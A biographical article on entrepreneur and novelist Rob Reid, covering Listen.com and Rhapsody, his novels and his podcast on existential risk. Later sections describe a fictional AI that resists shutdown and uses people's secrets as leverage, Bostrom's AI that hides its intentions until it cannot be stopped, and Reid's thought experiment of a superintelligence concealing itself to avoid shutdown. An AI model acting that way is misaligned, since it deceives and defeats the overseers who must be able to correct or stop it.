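# Rob Reid: from Listen.com founder to novelist and podcaster on existential risk

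## Education, early books and Listen.com, to 2003

Rob Reid is an American entrepreneur, author, podcaster and venture investor. In 1999 he started Listen.com, the San Francisco company behind the music-streaming service Rhapsody. After its sale he turned to fiction, beginning with *Year Zero*, a satire of music copyright. While researching a second novel, he became involved in the debate on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or civilization is permanently ruined. He worries most about synthetic biology, the design and building of genetic material and organisms, because it could enable small groups to engineer pandemics. He has also written about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Privatizing the Apocalypse*, the podcaster Sam Harris (2026) interviewed Reid about pandemic risk, lone terrorists and how AI might help people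 make biological weapons.

### Stanford, Cairo and Silicon Valley

According to his autobiographical page, *About Rob Reid*, Reid grew up in Connecticut, went to public schools and studied Arabic and modern Middle Eastern history at Stanford. He then went to Cairo on a Fulbright scholarship.

After Cairo, Reid joined the consulting firm Bain and then went, "by way of Warsaw", to Harvard Business School. His first book, *Year One*, describes student life at the school. William Morrow published the hardcover in 1994; sources that give 1995 appear to be counting from the Avon paperback. Also in 1994, Reid moved to Silicon Valley to work for Silicon Graphics, a maker of powerful graphics computers. He managed the company's relations with Netscape, whose Navigator browser gave most people their first view of the web. He then took a junior post at a venture capital firm, 21st Century Internet Venture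 Partners.

### *Architects of the Web*

Both jobs put Reid close to the people in his second book, *Architects of the Web* (1997). Each chapter follows one founder or engineer. *Classic Books on the Internet* (Solock, 1997) lists all eight: Marc Andreessen of Netscape; Rob Glaser of RealAudio, which brought sound to the browser; Kim Polese, who worked on the Java programming language and then ran Marimba; Mark Pesce, who originated VRML, a language for three-dimensional scenes on the web; Ariel Poler of I/PRO, which audited visits to websites; Jerry Yang of Yahoo; Andrew Anker of the online magazine HotWired; and Halsey Minor of the technology site CNET. Glaser's company bought Reid's company, Listen.com, in 2003.

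The book is about how to make money on the web. Reid argued that a company can win market share by giving a service away and find revenue later, and that starting early is an advantage because "traffic on the Web begets more traffic." The revenue comes from advertising. A site's log files record who looked at which page, and an auditor such as I/PRO can certify the count, so advertisers no longer have to guess what audience they are paying for. In the CNET chapter, page views are a kind of inventory, and editors use what readers have already clicked on to shape what they publish.

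*Praise for Architects of the Web*, a page on Reid's own site, After On, quotes *The Economist* calling the book the best attempt yet to chronicle the beginnings of the new medium. It also quotes *Fortune*, which expected the book to become the definitive early history of the eight companies. The trade magazine Computer Business Review liked the way Reid caught the excitement of the period but found most of his observations "far from original" and judged him too close to his subject to be objective or critical. Solock admired the personal stories but thought the technical explanations were rushed. Solock also complained that Reid never asked whether an open field of start-ups would give way to a few dominant firms, even though Microsoft kept turning up in the chapters as a competitor.

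Reid was right about advertising. Ads aimed at measured, targeted audiences became the main way to fund free services on the web, and publishers learned to treat page views as inventory. His confidence in particular technologies and companies proved misplaced: VRML faded, Java did not displace the desktop operating system, Netscape lost its market to Microsoft, and Yahoo's early start did not protect it from Google. Solock was more farsighted than Reid about concentration. The book has kept some readers as a work of history. The host of the Internet History Podcast, in *Robert Reid*, credits it with helping to inspire the show and found several of the first guests in its Netscape chapter.

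### From directory to streaming service

Listen.com began as a directory of music available for download, supported by advertising, much like the Yahoo that Reid had written about. According to RealNetworks' *Form 8-K/A* (2003), a securities filing that includes Listen.com's audited accounts, the company was incorporated as October Media on 23 December 1998 and began operating in January 1999. Reid describes himself as the solo founder. The accounts record an issue of 8.2 million shares in 1998 to "a founder", which is consistent with his description but doesn't prove it. Investors bought about $41 million of preferred stock by the end of 1999 and another $76 million in 2000.

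Listen.com's advertising revenue was far too small to justify such sums. In 2001 it was $1.6 million, more than a third of it from swapping banner space with other sites, against operating expenses of $29.1 million.

Few music fans needed a guide to legal downloads anyway. Napster, which also appeared in 1999, let users copy songs from one another's computers for free. Stereophile's *Coming Soon* estimates that it had between 60 and 70 million users at its peak. According to Richard Poynder's *Cory Doctorow Interview*, the American record companies' trade association sued Napster in December 1999. The copyright litigation led Napster to stop its file-swapping in July 2001, but the record companies had yet to offer a paid service that people wanted.

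In September 2000 Listen.com acquired WiredPlanet, which had technology for internet radio. On 6 April 2001 it bought TuneTo.com for about $5.4 million, comprising $4 million in cash, 1.28 million Listen.com shares and some expenses. TuneTo.com's engineers had a prototype, called Aladdin, for playing any chosen song on request, and this became the core of Rhapsody. According to Streaming Media's *Listen.com Launches Music Subscription Service*, the system coped with slow connections by keeping encrypted copies of music on the subscriber's hard drive, so that playback needed very little new data.

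Listen.com found music rights harder to get than software. A streaming service needs licences for two copyrights in each recorded song, one in the composition, which a music publisher usually controls, and one in the recording, which usually belongs to a record company. In November 2001 Listen.com reached an agreement with the Harry Fox Agency, which licenses compositions on behalf of American publishers. According to Clint Boulton's *Listen.com Pumps up Volume on Rhapsody* (2001), Listen.com promised an advance of up to $500,000 against royalties that the US Copyright Office had not yet set. It had licensed recordings from 46 independent labels, and the classical label Naxos supplied a large part of the music. All five major record companies had invested in Listen.com, but none had yet licensed it a catalogue.

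Rhapsody opened on 3 December 2001, according to press reports that day, though the audited accounts give 4 December. Sean Ryan was the company's chief executive by then. Subscribers paid $5.95 a month for either the classical or the general catalogue, or $7.95 for both. Techdirt's *First Music Subscription Service* (2001) asked who would pay for limited, streaming-only music when free services offered more, and suggested that the companies were "in denial".

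### Was it "the first Spotify"?

Reid writes that Rhapsody was "the first Spotify" in every meaningful sense, and that Listen.com was the first online company to sign full-catalogue licences with all the major labels. Both claims can be checked against two rivals owned by the record companies. MusicNet belonged to Warner, BMG, EMI and RealNetworks, and reached the public through RealNetworks' RealOne service. Pressplay belonged to Universal and Sony. The table compares the three services at launch, drawing mainly on Streaming Media and on DW's *Online Music at a Price* (2001).

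| | Rhapsody | MusicNet (RealOne) | Pressplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3 or 4 December 2001 | 4 December 2001 | Later in December 2001 |
| Major labels in the catalogue | None | Warner, BMG, EMI | Universal, Sony, EMI |
| Monthly price | $5.95 to $7.95 | $9.95 | From $9.95 |
| What the fee bought | Unlimited streaming | About 100 downloads, lost on cancelling | A quota of streams and downloads |

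Rhapsody launched at most a day ahead of its rivals, but its terms matter more. MusicNet and Pressplay limited how much their customers could play, whereas Rhapsody subscribers could play any track in the catalogue as often as they liked for one fee, an arrangement that Spotify, Apple and others later adopted. Reid's comparison is fair to that extent, but "every meaningful sense" goes too far. Spotify, which launched in 2008, built its audience with a free tier paid for by advertising. Rhapsody in 2001 worked only on a personal computer, did not let subscribers move songs to a portable player, and had almost none of the music in the charts. *Rob Reid*, a biography from his publisher Penguin Random House, credits him with creating the model, but it was not his work alone, and the TuneTo.com engineers and Ryan have a claim to part of the credit.

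The catalogue filled up over the next seven months. Sue Zeidler, in *Listen.com launches fee-based online music service*, reported that the major labels had begun to ease their terms while under federal antitrust scrutiny, which gave Listen.com some help in securing licences. On 1 July 2002 the company announced a licence from Universal, the last of the five majors. Michael Singer (2002), in *Listen.com Collects 'Em All*, reported that it had already signed for the full digital catalogues of BMG, EMI, Sony and Warner. The on-demand service now cost $9.95 a month.

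Reid's second claim looks sound for subscription streaming, since MusicNet and Pressplay had each started with three of the five majors, and Ryan said in July 2002 that Rhapsody's selection was more complete than theirs. The claim is less secure for every "online company", as Reid words it. Boulton had written in December 2001 that RioPort, which was preparing a download service, had also turned to all five majors for access to their catalogues. But he said the same of Listen.com before it had a licence from any major, and he did not say how much of each catalogue RioPort had obtained. "Full" also needs qualifying, because a label could license only recordings for which it held digital rights and which it was willing to release online. Zeidler's sources expected the new services to open without some music by the Beatles and the Eagles.

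### The flat fee and the 99-cent download

The strongest competition came from Apple's iTunes Music Store, which opened on 28 April 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each without a subscription (Apple, 2003). About ten dollars bought ten songs to keep from Apple, or a month's access to Rhapsody's whole library, which held more than 350,000 tracks by that August (RealNetworks, 2003). Rhapsody subscribers lost access when they stopped paying, but they could burn a track to CD for another 79 cents (RealNetworks, 2003). This was 20 cents less than Apple's price, so a customer who cared only about owning music would have had to burn some 50 tracks a month to recover the subscription fee. The subscription suited people who wanted to hear a lot of unfamiliar music and did not mind renting it.

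Rhapsody's income depended on how many people stayed subscribed, whereas Apple's rose with each song sold. Rhapsody also had to pay for licences before it had many subscribers. From September 2001, Listen.com committed to $6.5 million in non-refundable advances for music rights, most of which it could set against later royalties. Subscriptions brought in $84,000 in the first half of 2002, about $549,000 in the second half, when Universal's music was available, and $1.94 million in the first half of 2003. At the full monthly price, that last figure implies roughly 32,000 subscribers. The true number may have been somewhat different, because distribution partners kept a mark-up and CD burning added some income, but the estimate is consistent with the analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *RealNetworks Takes Stake in Listen.com*, who put the number well under 100,000.

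Listen.com was growing too slowly for the cash it had. It lost $19.1 million in 2002. In May of that year it also spent $20.1 million buying back preferred shares that had originally brought in about $99 million, mostly at a fifth of the price investors had paid. The buyback used more than half the cash and short-term investments it had held at the start of the year. By December it had $4.1 million left, and its auditors expressed substantial doubt that it could continue as a going concern. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that it had recently laid off a third of its 75 employees.

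### The sale to RealNetworks, and the $230 million

RealNetworks, Glaser's company, began lending Listen.com money in January 2003 and agreed on 21 April to buy it, a week before Apple opened its store. Ryan Naraine's *Listen.com to Become Part of Real* (2003) put the price at about $36 million, made up of $17.3 million in cash and some 4.1 million RealNetworks shares. When the sale closed on 4 August, RealNetworks valued it at $46.2 million. The larger figure includes $7.3 million that RealNetworks had already lent and a $1.5 million payment that depended on a milestone, and it uses a slightly higher share price. Either figure was well under half of what investors had put in, though some had recovered part of their money in the buyback. Reid signed the merger agreement as the shareholders' representative and joined RealNetworks as vice president of strategic development.

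Some accounts give a much higher price. CJR's *Copyright and punishment*, for example, wrongly states that Reid sold Rhapsody to MTV for $230 million, six years after founding it. In August 2007 RealNetworks, which had by then owned Rhapsody for four years, formed a joint venture called Rhapsody America with MTV Networks, part of Viacom. The venture was to combine Rhapsody with MTV's own music service, URGE (RealNetworks, 2007). RealNetworks kept 51 per cent and MTV Networks took 49. The $230 million was the face value of a note that MTV Networks undertook to pay into the venture over five years, and the venture in turn committed itself to spending heavily on advertising with MTV. RealNetworks' results for 2009 show both the note payments and the advertising purchases. Listen.com's former shareholders had no share in the $230 million.

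Reid himself says that he sold the company to RealNetworks, which then co-owned and ran Rhapsody with MTV "for many years". This avoids the mistake but overstates the length of the partnership, which lasted less than three years. In February 2010 the two owners announced that they would spin Rhapsody off as an independent company. RealNetworks would contribute $18 million and each owner would keep an equal minority stake, according to the Jamaica Observer's *RealNetworks, MTV to spin off Rhapsody* (2010).

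Reid also became the founding outside board member of IGN, a publisher of video-game websites, in March 1999. IGN's parent went public a year later, and News Corp bought it for $650 million in 2005. Rhapsody bought the Napster business in 2011, took the Napster name in 2016, and was sold three more times. After Sony Music sued over unpaid royalties in 2025, the company gave up music streaming for AI products at the start of 2026.

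## The novels Year Zero and After On, 2012 to 2017

Reid's first novel, *Year Zero*, came out in July 2012, nine years after he sold Listen.com and fifteen after *Architects of the Web*. He has given two explanations for why it is about music licensing. When Brooke Gladstone interviewed him for WNYC Studios that year, she asked whether the book was a fever dream of revenge. Reid said no. He had begun with the idea of aliens who love human music, then realized that his years in online music had taught him about something "really hysterical", American copyright law. In *Music Piracy*, a later podcast note, he described the novel as "a sort of primal scream therapy" after years of imploring the music industry to let him launch Rhapsody. Both explanations can be true, since he could have started with the aliens and then drawn on his frustration with the industry to develop the story.

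### How the aliens get into debt

The aliens of *Year Zero* surpass humanity at everything except music. In 1977 they pick up a broadcast of the American sitcom *Welcome Back, Kotter*, and its theme song is so much better than anything they have composed that many of them die of joy. The survivors copy Earth's pop songs for decades before they discover how much they owe for copyright infringement.

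Matt Hilliard, reviewing the book for the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, explains that Reid works out the debt with some care. The aliens' customs require them to respect the property laws of any young species they have not yet contacted. They made their copies at a facility in the United States, so American penalties apply. Those penalties also cover music from almost every other country because of the Berne Convention, a treaty under which countries protect one another's authors. The total would bankrupt the universe, and one alien faction would rather destroy the Earth than pay.

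Two friendlier aliens take the problem to Nick Carter, a junior copyright lawyer they have mistaken for the Backstreet Boy of the same name. Nick's boss, Judy Sherman, keeps the law favourable to the music industry by flattering a senator who fancies himself a songwriter. A footnote identifies the senator as Orrin Hatch, who did write songs. Reid told WNYC Studios that he had quite a collection of Hatch's CDs. In *Rhapsody's Rob Reid*, an interview with The Verge from the month of publication, he said that the aliens' world and the one where the media industry meets Washington are equally surreal, "but only one of those realms is made up."

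The law behind the joke is real. A copyright owner who sues in the United States can ask for statutory damages instead of proving what the infringement cost. A court normally sets these at between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Congress set the $150,000 maximum in 1999. Reid usually calls it a fine for one copy of one song, which is slightly wrong because the money goes to the copyright owner and the limit applies to each song, however many copies the infringer makes. An alien who copied "Stayin' Alive" a trillion times would owe no more for it than one who copied it once. The universe in the novel still goes bankrupt because it has so many listeners who like so many songs.

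### The arithmetic of "The $8 billion iPod"

Reid tried out the same joke in March 2012 at TED, a conference of short talks that draws executives from both Hollywood and Silicon Valley. Congress had just shelved SOPA, an anti-piracy bill that the two industries had fought over. In *The $8 billion iPod* (2012), he presents himself as an expert in "copyright math", which involves taking the entertainment lobby's numbers literally and working out what they would imply. The talk has had more than three million views. The table shows his main calculations.

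| Result | Calculation | Input he ridicules |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million of stolen music on a 1999 player | 10 songs × $150,000 | The $150,000 maximum |
| $8 billion of stolen music on an iPod Classic | 53,333 songs × $150,000 | The $150,000 maximum |
| $50 billion a year lost to ringtone piracy | $58 billion claimed loss − $8 billion fall in music sales | The $58 billion |
| About minus 58,000 jobs in film and music | 270,000 + 45,000 − 373,000 claimed job losses | The 373,000 |

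The figures Reid gave in his talk do not add up to the $8 billion in its title. He told the audience that an iPod Classic holds 40,000 songs, which at $150,000 each comes to only $6 billion. He explained the difference afterwards in *The numbers behind the Copyright Math* (2012). Apple advertised 40,000 songs, but Reid assumed three-minute tracks at about a megabyte a minute, so 160 gigabytes would hold 53,333. He was running over time and left this out of the talk. The choice of capacity hardly matters to his point, since even at the $750 minimum, 53,333 songs would come to $40 million.

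Reid conceded that no court had ever imposed the maximum damages for a song. But he pointed out that record companies had sued more than 30,000 people, nearly all of whom settled rather than risk bankruptcy, and that one woman who went to trial faced $80,000 a song before a court reduced the award. ACT (2012), a technology trade group, replied that he was confusing consumer piracy with commercial piracy. It argued that nobody had ever sued a consumer over the songs on an iPod, and that any property right would give stupid results if owners enforced it at every opportunity. ACT was right about iPods, but the people the record companies accused of sharing files were also consumers.

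The $58 billion figure is an estimate of what piracy costs the American economy each year. Reid was willing to blame piracy for the fall in recorded-music sales from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $6.8 billion in 2010, but film, television, books and radio had all grown. He joked that the other $50 billion must have been lost from a market that did not exist in the 1990s, and suggested ringtones. At $1.39 each, that would be about 36 billion stolen ringtones a year, enough to play without a break for 34,000 years.

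Steve Siwek, the economist who produced the estimate, defended it in KNAU's *Laughing To Keep From Crying* (2012). He had counted video games and business software as well as music and film, and indirect effects across the economy as well as lost sales. Reid's survey of the media markets leaves out software, which explains part of the $50 billion he could not find. Reid's "negative employment" has a similar flaw, since it subtracts job losses estimated for the whole economy from the staff of two industries. His criticism of how lobbyists used the estimate was better founded. Joel Rose, who reported the story, noted that people who cited Siwek's study rarely mentioned the indirect effects, though they account for much of the total.

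Reid believes in intellectual property, but he told Rose that a $150,000 penalty for a 99-cent song makes its owners look like "a coddled interest group" instead of victims of theft. He also thinks the record companies brought much of the piracy on themselves. He told The Verge that they kept their catalogues off the legal market for three and a half years, while millions of people got used to taking music for free. Book publishers, by contrast, had 90 of the top 100 bestsellers on Amazon's Kindle the day it launched. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the publishers could learn from the music industry's mistakes.

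### Reception of *Year Zero*

Most critics found the book funny. Hilliard admired how thoroughly Reid works through his premise, down to how to stop billions of alien Who fans from overrunning the Earth. But he thought the characters were only types and that the plot would not have been enough without the jokes. Publishers Weekly, in a review reprinted by Apple Books, called it "shaky but funny". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was warmer, but it campaigns against the laws that Reid mocks and was about to host him for a reading.

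Several reviewers compared *Year Zero* to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a road. Gizmodo rejected the comparison in its review and called the novel a goofier sort of spoof. Hilliard compared it instead to Ernest Cline's *Ready Player One*, another adventure built on nostalgia for old pop culture.

Reid writes that *Year Zero* was "(briefly)" a *New York Times* bestseller. His publisher, Penguin, also calls him a *New York Times* bestselling author on its page for his second novel, *After On*. Neither gives the week or the position on the list.

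### The plot of *After On*

*After On: A Novel of Silicon Valley*, published on 1 August 2017, draws on start-ups and venture capital rather than the music business. Mitchell Prentice and two friends, Kuba and Danna, run Giftish.ly, a failing company founded on the hope that people would buy one another presents over social media and then boast about it. Its one valuable asset is an engine that came out of research into human emotions. Phluttr, a hugely popular social network and dating app, buys the company. Combined with everything Phluttr has collected about its users, the engine produces a conscious superintelligence that nobody meant to build.

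The new mind identifies as female, and her first thought is that the "lunatics" around her will try to kill her. The story then involves corporate assassins, secret national-security outfits and a near nuclear war with China, while Mitchell and his friends try to keep Phluttr from wiping out humanity or taking it over. Reid tells about a quarter of the story through invented documents. According to his *A Lightning Tour of the After On Universe*, these include twenty Amazon reviews, blog posts, press articles and extracts from a deliberately dreadful spy novel.

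Jason Sheehan (2017), in his NPR review *'After On' Sees The End Of The World In A Dating App*, compared the first third of the novel to a primer on getting rich in tech by being slightly cleverer and far more evil than everyone else. Reid had welcomed the trade in measured audiences in *Architects of the Web*, and Phluttr's owners take it much further. They hold every message their users have sent, which makes the real programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA) "seem quaint", according to Barnes & Noble's *After On Will Make You Rethink Your Relationship with Your Phone*. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced in Worlds Without End's *After On*, leaves open whether the network is a front for something more powerful than the NSA. Once Phluttr wakes up, the data gathered to sell and to spy give her a hold over people, because she knows everyone's secrets.

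### An AI brought up on gossip

Reid's main idea about Phluttr is that her origin determines what she wants. He writes that she takes her character from social networking, and so becomes a fourteen-year-old mean girl with superhuman abilities rather than "an omnicidal robot bent on humanity's extinction". Barnes & Noble's reviewer traces her immaturity to the emotional research she came from, and adds that she uses the behaviour of high-school girls as her guide to human strategy.

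On the podcast *The Art of Charm*, Reid contrasted Phluttr with Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. Writers on AI risk usually worry instead about an AI that harms people without hating them. In the standard example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it converts all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people, who are relevant to its goal only as material. The comparison between the novel and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came from a reviewer, in Mountain Beltway's *After On, by Rob Reid*, which doesn't mention the paperclips. The reviewer borrowed Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for the first superintelligence to dominate the world, and enjoyed the fact that Phluttr has one but is more interested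 in matchmaking.

Phluttr, like the paperclip maker, has reason to stop people from switching her off. Almost any goal gives an AI that reason, since it can achieve nothing once it is off, and Phluttr's first concern is to survive. But her other interests are human ones, so Mitchell and his friends have some hope of changing her mind. An indifferent optimizer would understand their arguments and carry on. Reid's version is more hopeful, provided that an AI really would absorb people's feelings along with their data, which he assumes more than he shows. Sheehan found the scenario "frighteningly believable" but still saw one "black box full of magical plot dust" at the point where the network becomes conscious. Reid's guess that advanced AI would learn from ordinary human conversation has held up better than his premise that it would emerge by accident. Today's language models learn from vast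 amounts of human writing, but companies build them on purpose.

Phluttr becomes intelligent and conscious in one step, although a program might outperform people at every task without having any experiences. Chris Anderson, then the head of TED and later Reid's business partner, credited the novel with "a surprisingly convincing theory of human consciousness" in an endorsement printed by Penguin. No one knows how a machine might become sentient, and Sheehan thought that Reid had only opinions about it.

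The characters in *After On* who want mass death are human. Reid told The Art of Charm that, besides superintelligence and synthetic biology, the novel deals with "nihilistic terrorism", in which attackers welcome their own deaths and want to kill as many people as possible. Knives, guns and bombs limit how many people they can kill. In a subplot about bioterrorism, Reid considers what such attackers might do without that limit. His biosecurity work began with this subplot. In 2021, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *The Existential Threat of Engineered Viruses and Lab Leaks*, he ranked synthetic biology well above super AI as a way humanity could destroy itself within thirty years.

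### Reviews, and the research behind the book

Kirkus Reviews (2017) called *After On* ambitious and often funny, and praised Reid for playing the AI's awakening fairly straight. The novelist Linda Nagata (2018), in *Recommended Listening*, loved the audiobook, though she wondered whether the long discussions of privacy, venture capital and super AI might be tedious on the page. Hugh Howey, who wrote *Wool*, called it the best account he had read of how superintelligence will arrive, in an endorsement quoted in Boing Boing's *After On* (2017). Penguin quotes Sheehan's line about "an extended philosophy seminar" run by Cold War spies, tech executives and a college stoner as if it described the whole novel, but Sheehan was describing the last third.

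Publishers Weekly's review of *After On* (2017) was the harshest. It called the pacing fast and funny but found the narrative "saturated with racism and sexism", presumably meant as irony, and the satire clunky at best. The opening chapter gives the charge of racism and sexism some support. The narrator jeers at people who say they feel "unsafe", Mitchell likens a poor neighbourhood to a native reservation, and the spy novel lingers on the curves of a Chinese assassin. The assassin passage is plainly a parody of bad thrillers, but the other two are harder to excuse as parody.

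Even the unfriendly reviewer did not fault the technology, which Reid had worked hard on. GamesBeat's *Sci-fi author Rob Reid targets book at the tech-savvy crowd via Medium* (2017) reports that he wrote the book after conversations with his friend Adam Gazzaley, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco. He then interviewed dozens of scientists and company founders. In *Introducing The After On Podcast* (2017), he explains that such people readily talk to a science fiction writer because so many trace their careers to stories they read when young. He needed the interviews because he sets his novels in roughly the present and tries to keep them consistent with current knowledge. But they also made him "prone to giddy tangents" that a story can hold only in small amounts. Most of what he learned did not fit into the 547-page novel, and he used some of it to make eight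 podcast episodes.

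## The After On podcast, 2017 to 2026

The eight podcast episodes that Reid made from his leftover research began appearing on the blog Boing Boing on 3 August 2017, two days after the novel came out. Techdirt (2018) called the series "a project to promote his latest novel", which fits the original format. Reid and his co-host, the technology podcaster Tom Merritt, opened each episode. Reid then interviewed an expert at length, and at the end he and Merritt related the interview to the story. Listeners who had not read the book could skip the last part.

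The first guest, Meron Gribetz, ran Meta, an augmented-reality headset company, years before Facebook took that name. The other episodes covered video games as medicine, digital rights, synthetic biology, quantum computing, terrorism, superintelligence and why we see no sign of aliens.

Reid continued the podcast after the first eight episodes. The guests that October included Sarah Parcak, who uses satellite images to find archaeological sites, and Chris Anderson of TED. By then Reid described the show as "a series of unhurried conversations with thinkers, founders, and scientists". Later guests discussed ageing, psychedelic drugs, dark matter, food allergies and the minds of octopuses.

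### Output, method and audience

The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists 62 numbered episodes of *The After On Podcast* up to March 2026, about 85 hours of audio. Most date from the first two years.

| Year | Numbered episodes |
|---|---|
| 2017 (from August) | 18 |
| 2018 | 24 |
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 |
| 2026 (to March) | 1 |

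About fifty of the 62 numbered episodes are interviews by Reid, counting each half of a two-part conversation separately. The rest are three episodes of audiobook excerpts, two announcements, three episodes in which Reid answers the questions, two solo episodes, one episode borrowed from another podcast and a repost.

Reid writes that he did the show full-time for "a couple of years" and typically spent 40 hours or more preparing for each scientific interview. He read a guest's papers and books and watched their lectures until he could plan a conversation that would pass on most of what he had learned. The claim is plausible, since 40 hours for each of fifty interviews comes to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, before any recording or editing. He remembers the interviews as "roughly two hours" long, but the median episode lasts 81 minutes.

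The audience figures also come from Reid, who puts his regular audience at "well north of 50,000 people" and says that two episodes eventually reached millions. He doesn't name the episodes or explain how he counted.

After July 2019 Reid released no episodes for eighteen months. He announced a new season in February 2021, but it had only three interviews. He now invests full-time and says he is lucky to manage one episode a year, roughly his pace since 2022. The latest episode, in March 2026, repeats a 2022 interview with the biologist Kevin Esvelt about virus discovery.

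### Guests on AI and the long-term future

In a 2017 post for Boing Boing, Reid called *Our Final Invention*, by James Barrat, one of his first guests, the "gateway drug" that got him thinking about super AI. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, had become worried about AI after interviewing Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told Reid that Hollywood had made the danger hard to take seriously. If the Centers for Disease Control issued a warning about vampires, he said, people would need time to stop laughing, and it might take an accident for them to take AI seriously. Reid had just published *After On*, a comic novel about a rogue AI that he also calls "a serious meditation on super AI risk".

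Rodney Brooks, the guest on episode 23 in March 2018, thought fears about AI were mistaken, and one listener, in *After On Podcast #23* (2018), noted his "sobering arguments against the idea of a coming AI apocalypse". Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and ran MIT's AI laboratory for a decade. In After On's *Episode 23*, Reid introduced him as someone who departs from "fashionable narratives" about super AI, self-driving cars and automation. Brooks worried more about a shortage of workers than a shortage of jobs. According to another listener's summary, Applied Abstractions' *Interesting interview with Rodney Brooks* (2018), he said that even China has too few factory workers, and that most of those it has spend their time waiting for expensive machines to finish.

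Brooks was setting out those arguments in essays at about the same time. Hauert's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* lists one from December 2017, "AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling". In another, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, he argued that people see a machine do one thing well and wrongly assume it has the broad competence of a person who could do the same. He also expected superintelligence to arrive only after people had lived with many weaker machines and learned to manage them. He did not believe a machine could be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals people had set for it, yet fail to understand that it was causing them problems.

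Stuart Russell, the guest on episode 47 in April 2019, disagrees with Brooks on that last point. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible*, published that October, he answers Brooks directly, arguing that a machine might understand that its plan harms people and carry on because nobody included the harm in its goal. As with Bostrom's paperclip maker, the danger comes from a fixed objective that omits some of what people care about. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they defer to people and accept correction.

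Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* singles out the chapter in which Russell argues against other leading AI researchers who think it is too early to worry. The Edge's *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?* recalls that Russell had told a lecture audience years earlier that human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". Russell and Reid also discussed a nearer danger, swarms of tiny drones that pick out and kill people without a human operator, as shown in the short film *Slaughterbots*.

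Brooks still believes that technology spreads slowly. In *The Myth Buster*, an article published by Robust AI, a robotics company he co-founded, he points out that most industrial robots still pick things up with suction cups or simple grippers, much as they did fifty years ago. This is a good reason to doubt that robots will suddenly replace most manual workers, but it does little to answer Russell, because a program can deceive people or break into computers without a robot body. Brooks's claim that AI was not powerful enough to need controlling was also easier to defend in 2017, before companies had built large language models.

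Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, appeared on episode 37 in October 2018. He was more concerned with what people might do with powerful technology than with what machines might want. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States), Rees gave civilization a 50-50 chance of surviving the century, according to *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (Illing, 2018). The estimate was his judgement after surveying the dangers. Reid's Boing Boing headline for the interview, *Will the human race survive the twenty-first Century?* (2018), is instead about human extinction, which is much less likely than the collapse of civilization.

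About nine-tenths of the conversation was about how to get through the century. Reid released it with "Privatizing the Apocalypse", the first of four weekly articles, which quoted Rees several times. In After On's *Episode 37* he wrote that new technologies could get out of control or fall into the hands of "deeply malevolent parties", which in the worst case could wipe out humanity. Five months later he discussed the danger from malevolent parties in two episodes with the investor Naval Ravikant.

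Reid's enthusiasm for a guest doesn't show that he agrees with them. He called Brooks arguably the world's most accomplished roboticist, but did not say that Brooks had talked him out of worrying. In *Episode 47*, he said of Russell, "If AI scares him, it should scare you too." This is an appeal to Russell's authority, and Brooks, who has comparable authority, is not scared. But it does show that Reid sided with Russell. Reid considers super AI a serious danger, though he ranks engineered pandemics well above it. On his website, he sees "extraordinary risk", as well as immense promise, where AI meets synthetic biology. His case for worrying about misaligned AI seems to come largely from Barrat and Russell. His more distinctive concern, about what malicious people could do with new technology, is closer to Rees's.

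### Generative AI and the Substack, 2023

Reid returned to AI in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Episode 59 is a 32-minute talk on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. He used it to announce a free Substack newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 66 issues and includes Reid's own list of his main subjects: pandemic resilience, climate change, energy security, food security and generative AI.

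In one post Reid compared TikTok with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. He wrote that TikTok does not make its own videos, but few of them would exist without its success and huge audience. The comparison is useful up to a point, but people still have to film TikTok's videos, which limits how many there can be, whereas a generative system can produce new material for as long as someone pays for the computing.

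Another post warned that the "pig butchering" scam was about to go mainstream. In this fraud, a criminal befriends a stranger online, often over weeks, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Most of the work is writing friendly messages, which a chatbot can do cheaply for many victims at once.

In episode 60, in June 2023, Reid asked whether generative AI would bring a "dark tsunami" of deepfakes, fabricated recordings that make people appear to say or do things they never did. This danger comes from people using AI to deceive and does not depend on a machine having its own goals. His guests were Sam Harris, who had already talked with him about AI risk in 2017, and Zohaib Ahmed, the chief executive of Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices. Ahmed knew how good the fakes were becoming, but he also had a commercial interest in the technology.

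### The "shy super AI"

Reid had promised his newsletter readers more frequent episodes, but the next one did not appear until August 2024, fourteen months after the deepfakes discussion. Episode 61, *An "Observatory" for a Shy Super AI?*, is an 80-minute scripted monologue that Reid calls a "(mostly) playful thought experiment". In it, he asks whether people are already living, or might someday live, in "ignorant coexistence with a shy super AI".

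For that to be possible, a superintelligence would have to come into being without anyone noticing. It would then need a reason to stay hidden, and avoiding shutdown, which was also Phluttr's first concern, would be enough, especially while it still depended on people's computers. Nick Bostrom describes a related danger in *Superintelligence*, where an AI hides its intentions rather than its existence. It behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it.

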